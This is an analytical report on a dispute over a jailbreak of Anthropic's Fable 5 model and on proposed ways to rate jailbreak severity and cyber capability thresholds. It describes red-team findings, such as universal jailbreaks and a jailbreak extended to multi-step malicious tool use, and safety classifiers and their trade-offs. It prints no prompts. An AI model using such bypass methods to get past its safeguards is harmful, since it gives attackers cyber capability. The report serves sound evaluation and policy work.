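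Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this conclusion. According to SiliconANGLE, it had filed for a stock market listing days before the suspension, hoped for a $1 trillion valuation, and was losing revenue while the models were offline. It also ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. The government was not neutral either, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Anthropic was suing over it. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm against its own financial interest, which makes the alarm harder to dismiss.

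Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the evidence stayed private. Amazon did not publish its report, and a spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share the details of such discussions. The public has neither the list of vulnerabilities nor a government assessment of their severity. Anthropic named the models that reproduced the findings but did not say how many attempts they needed or how much direction its staff gave them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the jailbreak as minor at most, but noted that this view rested on very limited knowledge of the specifics.

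Both sides may have been right, because they were judging different things. Anthropic judged the answers Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials seem to have judged the model that produced them. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The government's earlier conduct fits this explanation. In April, as CNAS recounts, the UK's AISI took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and the US government imposed no export controls on that model.

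Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* presents the case for the officials' view. Anthropic had itself decided that the model without safeguards was too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might carry much of the same risk. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this concern, because it shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find but not whether the same technique would have worked on harder ones.

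Anthropic's reply depends on how it sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

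That is a confident judgement, given what AISI had already announced. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on the day of the release that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE reports that after two more days of testing, the team had extended the jailbreak so that the model would sometimes take several malicious steps with software tools. Malicious answers do not sound like routine defensive work.

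The dispute ended without a public ruling on severity. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected organisations and wrote of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic maintained, legitimate users now get more refusals because of a safeguard against something a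 much weaker model would also do.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It said that developers could not tell which findings were most urgent and governments could not tell when to act. To address this, in early July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

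The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same, or an expert must sort the good answers from the bad | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
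| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which scores 0 | The technique is already public, which earns the full score |

Capability gain, also called uplift, has a top score of 4. It is easy to confuse with ease of weaponization because both involve expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output is useful to someone who is already good at hacking. Raters score ease of weaponization by whether the attacker needs skill with language models, assuming they already have the jailbreak recipe. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code, but only for someone unusually skilled at prompting models, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

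The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the rater stops and assigns the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level.

The rater may then raise that level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software; there is no near-term fix; or the jailbreak could combine with other unfixed findings into something materially worse. The rule prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing result after calculating it, but it doesn't affect how the developer chooses the four scores.

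Adding the scores is reasonable if each level on the scale is several times worse than the last. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is roughly the help it gives, multiplied by the number of tasks it covers, multiplied by the chance that an attacker obtains it and gets it working. The logarithm of the danger is then the sum of the logarithms of those factors, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying the factors. The rule about zero gain also fits, because the product is zero if any factor is zero. Anthropic doesn't give this derivation and describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit".

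Because the scores for each axis are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that helps experts slightly but has spread all over the internet may get the same total as one that transforms an expert's work but is known only to the researcher who reported it. If that researcher's notes leaked, the second jailbreak's total would quickly rise, so a rating needs revision whenever the facts change.

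Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's worked examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a model reproducing a database attack from common tutorials as CJS-0.

### Log4Shell at two dates

The most instructive example in Anthropic's draft is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in the widely used logging component Log4j. The vulnerability became public in December 2021, and Anthropic rates the result of the jailbreak at different points in time.

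In the December 2021 versions, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the capability gain is above zero and the rater goes on to the other axes. If the technique works only for this vulnerability, its breadth is zero, which lowers the total. But Log4Shell was a new and critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, and Anthropic lists that kind of output as a reason to raise the final level.

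In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives the attacker nothing that a free tool would not, so the capability gain is zero, and the rater stops scoring and assigns CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each case, and only the baseline, the existing tools against which the rater measures uplift, has changed.

The Amazon report would also have been rated CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, since the jailbreak would then have added no capability. That rating would have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour, and Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute, which is a reason to examine the scale carefully. It is somewhat reassuring that Amazon, which raised the alarm, is one of the companies helping to write it.

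The Log4Shell example has the same gap that the Fable 5 dispute exposed. A model that finds Log4Shell under a jailbreak may also be able to find unknown vulnerabilities, and the same jailbreak may let a user ask for them. A rater who looks only at the reported output will record no gain. To measure how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, the rater has to try it on tasks that ordinary tools cannot do.

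### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum as an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the framework strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

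The framework again has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope determine a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood. The rater combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This should limit how far a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, as it can when scores are simply added. A jailbreak that adds very little capability could not be rated critical just because it is widely known.

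The Forum also gives more definite endpoints. Scope is 0 if the technique works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Ease of deployment ranges from a jailbreak that a knowledgeable person must steer throughout to one that lets a novice launch an automated attack with little effort.

For capability gain, a 0 means no improvement on what existing models and tools offer. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores 0 if the model does this no better than the services criminals already sell. A 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Because the 0 is defined relative to other tools and the 3 relative to the model's own abilities, a jailbreak of a mediocre model could meet both definitions by restoring its full abilities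 while giving an attacker nothing new. It seems sensible to score such a jailbreak 0, since the Forum treats a jailbreak with no gain as outside the purpose of the ratings.

The Forum cautions that a jailbreak rated 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard security ratings. Anthropic's label "None" doesn't include this caution.

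### What the CNAS axes and AIVSS add

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, before either industry scale and while Fable 5 was still offline. They are meant to help a government decide how to respond, and they cover more than cyberattacks. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains. Depth is whether it works for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

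Universality and diffusion correspond closely to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Depth is a useful addition with no direct counterpart in the CJS draft. In AISI's work on Fable 5, for example, the move from single malicious answers to occasional multi-step actions was an increase in depth. An attacker who gets a model to answer one question still has to carry out the attack, but one who can keep an agent working through a long task may have very little left to do.

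The CNAS axis for unlocks combines two questions that the industry scales handle differently: how severe the harm is, and whether the attacker could have caused it without the model. The lowest end covers content that is low in severity or already available elsewhere, and the highest covers severe harm that the attacker could not otherwise cause. CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could weigh them differently and reach different decisions about the same jailbreak.

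The procedure CNAS proposes is at least as valuable as the axes. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take in each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry before judging severity. Testing the variants would show how much a jailbreak can unlock beyond the reported output, and testing other models would establish the baseline without relying on the developer's word. CNAS then wants the response to rise with the assessed risk, from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

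OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing a much broader system called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It has reached version 0.8, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS. The system also covers tampering with training data, manipulation of models, and agents that act against their owners' intentions, and it focuses first on the risks of AI agents. It produces a numerical score, as CVSS does, and incorporates SSVC's decision-tree method.

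That focus on agents makes AIVSS a better fit than the CJS scale for hijacking attacks, where the agent's access matters more than the model's skill. A company running an agent built on Fable 5 could therefore find both systems useful, despite their similar purposes.

### What happens when the baseline moves

Anthropic and the Forum both measure capability gain against what attackers could do without the jailbroken model at the time of the rating. If *M* is what an attacker can do with the model and *B* is the best they could do without it, the gain is *M* − *B*. When all models improve together, *M* and *B* rise by similar amounts, so the gain stays small even though attackers can do far more damage.

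On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, but only slightly ahead of GLM-5.3, released in August. The two comparisons used different measures, but on this benchmark the gain from a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos Preview's skill shrank to almost nothing in about two months, without making the owners of vulnerable browsers any safer.

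A moving baseline is still the right one for deciding which jailbreak reports to handle first, because a developer wants to know whether blocking a jailbreak would prevent any harm. If attackers can get identical help from a free model, blocking the jailbreak prevents very little harm and may well hinder defenders. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers for Fable 5, which are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but generally to let it find vulnerabilities that those models can.

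Capability gain is much less suitable for judging how dangerous the situation has become. The Log4Shell example makes this easy to miss because the gain and the danger fell together. The baseline moved there because scanners began to detect the vulnerability, and defenders can run a scanner as easily as attackers can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this kind of change when it notes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. But the baseline also moves when a free model becomes able to write working exploits. The capability gain from a jailbreak is then zero, as it was with Log4Shell, but this time because attackers already have what they wanted.

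Another problem arises if the baseline includes other companies' models with their safeguards bypassed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, report that research involving one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If two equally capable models both have such jailbreaks, each developer could point to the other's model as an existing tool and rate its own jailbreak at zero. Neither would have a reason to fix its model first, although fixing both would take the capability away from most attackers.

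The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practice among developers. The Forum's new framework keeps the moving baseline, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, a 0 given in 2026 is unlikely to mean the same as a 0 given in 2028.

A partial remedy would be to date every rating, name the tools and models in its baseline, and record how well the jailbroken model performed on a fixed set of tasks. Assessors could then use the relative score to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and the fixed measure to tell whether a long run of zeros came from better defences or from better-equipped attackers.

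### The lesson of CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. CVSS has a mixed reputation among its users. Resilient Cyber cites ACM research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. A vulnerability can score high even if no attacker has ever used it and the organisation keeps the affected product off the internet. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC's decision tree, in directive BOD 26-04.

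The CJS level is designed to be a priority score, so it is fair to judge it as one. Anthropic says it wants a shared standard to help developers sort new findings, and it proposes to calibrate its own response by the result. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The jailbreak scales therefore can't be defended the way CVSS usually is, on the grounds that it never claimed to set priorities. That defence is fair for CVSS because FIRST, which owns it, describes it as a way to produce "a numerical score reflecting its severity", as quoted in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, and severity is only one part of priority.

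It has some advantages in that role. Two of its four axes address how soon a jailbreak could turn into real attacks, but they rely on a rater's advance estimates. Software security now has a better tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires.

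EPSS works because security companies observe attacks on networks worldwide and share data about them. A comparable system for jailbreaks would need a record of which ones attackers use. For hosted models, most of that evidence is presumably in the developers' logs, and for open-weight models running on private machines, there may be none. Until such a record exists, no one can check whether jailbreaks at CJS-3 cause more harm than those at CJS-1.

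Resilient Cyber also objects that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS lets each user adjust a score for their circumstances, but in Resilient Cyber's experience most organisations never do. The jailbreak scales will probably have the same problem. A developer can rate what a technique does to its model, but it doesn't know what every customer has connected the model to.

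### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks when they rate their own models, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They say the rubrics are mostly unpublished and so inconsistent that one company might give its top severity rating to a finding another company would barely care about. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and says that even in this testing, developers dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes. Some reports never reach anyone who could rate them. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

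The published CJS draft partly addresses this complaint, because outsiders can now see the criteria and argue about a score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who use it do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to the pressure that followed the suspension, since Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks remains closed.

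Even when the rubric is public, the developer still applies it. The most consequential judgement on the CJS scale is whether the capability gain is zero, because a finding of zero can end the scoring by itself. That judgement depends on tests of other models, which the developer may run in private. When Anthropic later reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, readers had to take the grading on trust. The statement may well be true, but a developer with weaker safeguards could honestly report the same thing if it searched less thoroughly or applied a stricter standard for what counts as a capability gain.

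Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers who disagree with a rating should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the override would appear in published statistics, so a developer that regularly gave low ratings would damage its reputation. Eventually, they want a third-party clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company at once. They base this idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

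Resilient Cyber also proposes that an outside body own the scale, and suggests OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. OWASP's founding group for AIVSS already includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, so developers would still be involved if OWASP owned the scale, but they would no longer control the definition of a capability gain by themselves. They would probably still have to supply much of the evidence, because only the developer can readily compare a jailbroken model with the same model running without its safeguards.

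## How test results become capability levels

To rate a jailbreak by what it unlocks, assessors need to measure what the model can do. Tests produce counts and percentages, but developers promise to act on named levels such as "High" or "Critical". To get from a test to a level, an assessor describes a route to severe harm, identifies the steps that hold most attackers back, builds tasks that test those steps, chooses the score that marks the threshold, and assigns the level. All of this involves expert judgement, and a different judgement can change the level even when the model's answers stay the same.

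### One cyberattack from start to level

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents, for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They picked seven kinds of attack to represent the rest, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability that the software's supplier doesn't yet know about. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to become easier with AI. The last criterion is partly a forecast, so the choice of attacks depends on what the experts expect AI to be good at.

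Rodriguez and colleagues divide cyberattacks into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final aim, such as stealing data. Stages that take the attacker a lot of time, money or skill are bottlenecks. In a zero-day attack, for example, finding the unknown vulnerability can take an expert months. A model that made this stage much easier would put the attack within reach of many more people, while help with a stage that was already easy would change very little.

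To find the bottlenecks, the team used the security company Mandiant's timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how much each stage had cost attackers in past cases. The team acknowledges that these estimates are subjective and depend on context.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. A model is unlikely to have seen these challenges in training. Each one tests at least one bottleneck skill. Experts sorted the challenges by the skill an attacker would need, partly by comparing them with public tasks. The team then gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well behind the best models, and let it run up to 30 commands per challenge.

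| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model follows basic instructions) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Hard | 12 | 1 | 8% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. They give no pass mark for this overall judgement.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to set a capability level. The assessor chooses a cut-off success rate in advance, such as 10%, and plots the model's success rate against difficulty. The curve normally falls as difficulty rises, and the model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses the cut-off. In the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate is above 10% for Medium and below it for Hard, so its level would be about Medium.

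That result could easily have been different. With a cut-off of 20%, the same model would be at Easy, and with a cut-off of 5%, it would be at Hard. If it had solved one more hard challenge, its success rate on those challenges would have been 17%, enough for Hard at the original cut-off. Irregular recommends running every test several times because models are inconsistent. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each challenge, but the result would still depend on only 12 hard challenges. The label "Hard" also reflects only the judgment of the experts who sorted the challenges.

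A single level also hides differences between skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of challenges about avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The zero-day attack depends heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities, the model's weakest skill, so "Medium" may well overstate how much the model would help with that attack. But Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at avoiding detection because those challenges required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, some of the gap between skills comes from the format of the tasks.

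Irregular keeps a separate level for each skill and compares these levels with sets of minimum requirements. There are usually several ways to carry out an attack, and each set lists the skill levels that one of them requires. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. Suppose an attacker can get into a company either by finding and exploiting a zero-day, which requires Hard in both skills, or by phishing an employee and moving through the network, which requires Medium in both. A model at Medium in all four skills fails the first set but meets the second, so it poses the risk. An average over the four skills could easily miss this, because strength in a skill that the attack doesn't need would count as much as strength in one that it does.

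The requirements in that example are invented, and Irregular doesn't supply real ones. It thinks each organisation should derive them from its own threat modelling, a separate analysis of who might attack, how and with what resources. Irregular's method therefore produces a difficulty level, and someone still has to decide at which level the model becomes dangerous.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose a different link between scores and danger, based on attackers' costs. They would track the cost of a basket of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year. A model that cut months of expert work to a few days would lower the price of every attack that needs that work. Cost is an appealing measure because attackers and defenders both care about it, but the published results are mostly success rates. A 14% success rate can't be converted into a saving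 without estimates of how much each failed attempt costs the attacker and how easily the attacker can recognise a success.

### What developers mean by their levels

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds among the features shared by twelve developers' policies. The thresholds vary widely between developers.

OpenAI's current definitions are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still applied version 2 when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September. Google's definitions are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, it added lower thresholds for some risks,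 called Tracked Capability Levels.

| Level | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or, given only a broad goal, devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes all the work of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
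| Google, Tracked | No such level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
| Google, Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Google's levels in the last column also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and reserves CB-2 for help with novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level also mentions novel threats, but that isn't enough to treat it as equivalent to CB-2, because a model could reach Critical by making a known, regulated biological agent without human help.

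The definitions also differ in whom the model helps. OpenAI's High level for biology is about people who lack knowledge, whereas Google's levels are about people who lack resources. A wealthy group with no scientific training fits OpenAI's description better, and a trained biologist with very little money fits Google's. A model that mainly explains basic laboratory methods would help the wealthy group much more than the biologist.

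OpenAI bases its cyberattack level on what the model can automate, while Google bases its level on how much harm the model's help would add. A model that made skilled hackers ten times faster but still needed them at every stage might reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this problem and says such a model is frightening enough to count. A model could also reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's if it automated attacks but defenders used automation to block most of them.

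OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google gives no number for "severe" or "significant" harm. An attack that killed 300 people would fall short of OpenAI's definition, but readers can't tell whether Google would call it severe or significant.

Both companies measure the added harm against a fixed baseline. For biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. These baselines differ slightly, since Google's would include a better conventional vulnerability scanner released in 2026. Because the baselines are fixed, a model that has reached a threshold stays above it however good its competitors become, unlike on the jailbreak scales, where the baseline moves.

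Google does consider competitors' models later, when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It may then take into account that another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. Two models at the same Google level could therefore get different safeguards, depending on what other companies had already released.

OpenAI and Google also attach different consequences to the levels they call "critical". OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at High before releasing it, and for a model at Critical while still developing it. Under its table of levels, OpenAI must also halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a model reaches one of Google's critical levels for misuse, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before most external releases.

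The companies also choose their risks differently. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria, including that someone can build a test for it. This criterion is sensible for a scheme that relies on tests, but it may leave a serious risk without a threshold because the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research, while Google includes them in its existing level for weapons.

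### Who decides that a model has reached a level

None of the definitions in the table includes a test score. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That is a large improvement, but the definition of High gives no way to tell whether 76% is enough. OpenAI chose to plan as though each new model could reach High as a precaution, rather than because of a measured result.

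In August 2026 OpenAI staff combined internal test results for GPT-6 Astra with expert assessments and concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September OpenAI believed that the model met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. Experts decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be. They also decide how many people a model must be able to help. As ailabwatch points out, it isn't clear whether a model reaches High for biology if it would enable one novice in 10,000 to create a weapon, or only if it would enable all of them.

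Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to give itself some warning. An alert may combine test results, expert assessments and other information. If a model triggers an alert, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level. It may then strengthen its safeguards, or, if it decides that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold. Raising the threshold can be reasonable, because a test can turn out to be easier than its designers thought. But this option also lets a company loosen its own threshold after a model has triggered an alert, and an outsider would need to see the company's reasoning to tell whether the change was justified. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

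A model reaches one of Google's critical levels for AI research if it has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Google doesn't expect anyone outside the company to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than its own staff do, so the pace of its own work gives it more direct evidence by which to partly judge this level. It can't judge weapons or cyberattack capabilities this way, because an attacker might try much harder than the testers.

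In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late 2026, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It proposes that developers share capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better.

A shared number would at least show when two companies were treating similar models differently. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.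 Even a perfectly comparable value would measure general ability. It would not identify the bottleneck that a model removes, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they write exploits.

### Counting new vulnerabilities or repeating a fixed test

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it tested the model by having it search real software for zero-days and write exploits for them. Success on such a test is strong evidence that the capability exists, because the answers could not have been in the training data if nobody knew them. The test also has no maximum score.

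Counts of newly discovered vulnerabilities are hard to compare between models. Suppose a model finds 100 unknown vulnerabilities in a browser, and the supplier fixes them all. A later model searches the same browser and finds 40. It may be worse at the task, or 40 may be all that were left. Testing the later model on the old version doesn't solve the problem, because the 100 vulnerabilities are now public and may be in its training data. The count also depends on which programs the researchers searched, how long they let the model run, and how many of its reports people had time to confirm.

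In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, which Anthropic published in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say such results are useful for showcasing a model, but they prefer tests that give precise measurements. They say that no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it was introduced. By May two new tests were available, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the researchers added an updated version of their own SCONE-bench. All three use known vulnerabilities, so other researchers can repeat the tasks with other models.

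| Test | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Ran code of its choice in 21 | No other model managed one with the same set-up |
| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 157 successes | Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 |
| SCONE-bench | 12 vulnerable smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency | All 12, for $35 million in simulated theft | The next model took about $20 million |

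On ExploitBench, each model had up to 300 turns per attempt. It made three attempts at each vulnerability in the ordinary version of the test, and three more in a version that prompted it to keep going if it stopped early or to finish if it was running out of turns. A program scored the attempts, with no human or AI judge. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the ExploitBench team, which verified the results. The table leaves out one model, which succeeded on 2 of the 41 vulnerabilities, because it used a private set of supporting tools.

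Mythos Preview has had three quite different results on ExploitBench. In this study, it succeeded on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities, or 51%. CAISI later gave it 57% of the available points, and in Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3 it produced a complete exploit in 14% of attempts. All three can be right because they measure different things. The 51% counts a vulnerability if any attempt succeeded, the 57% includes credit for partial progress, and the 14% is the share of all attempts that fully succeeded. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have crossed it on the first two measures but fallen far short on the third.

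ExploitGym gave the models two hours per task, with certain security defences switched off. The 157 successes include only exploits that used the vulnerability named in the task, as judged by another AI model. Counting exploits that used other vulnerabilities raises Mythos Preview's total to 226, against 36 for Opus 4.6. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is about tenfold by the strict count and sixfold by the looser one. The strict count better measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, although an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

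SCONE-bench has the smallest set of tasks and the most unusual score. Cheng and colleagues used only exploits reported after the newest training cut-off among the models, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. They gave each model eight tries and added up the simulated proceeds. The sum depends on how much money each contract held, so a single contract holding a lot of money can greatly change the ranking. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Cheng and colleagues report that the proceeds have doubled about every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, but with so few contracts this is weak evidence about the general pace of progress.

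Mythos Preview came first on all three tests, which is stronger evidence for its ranking than any single score. But Anthropic ran many of the trials itself and has commercial reasons to show that its model is powerful. This is less of a concern because of ExploitBench's checks and because others can run the tests.

Other developers have begun to use these tasks. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Carbon model scored 54.8% on ExploitGym without guardrails, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. That is about three times Mythos Preview's score of 17% (157 successes), but the scores are comparable only if Google used the same time limit, defences and definition of success. Testers have to agree on these conditions, as well as use the same tasks, to compare models fairly.

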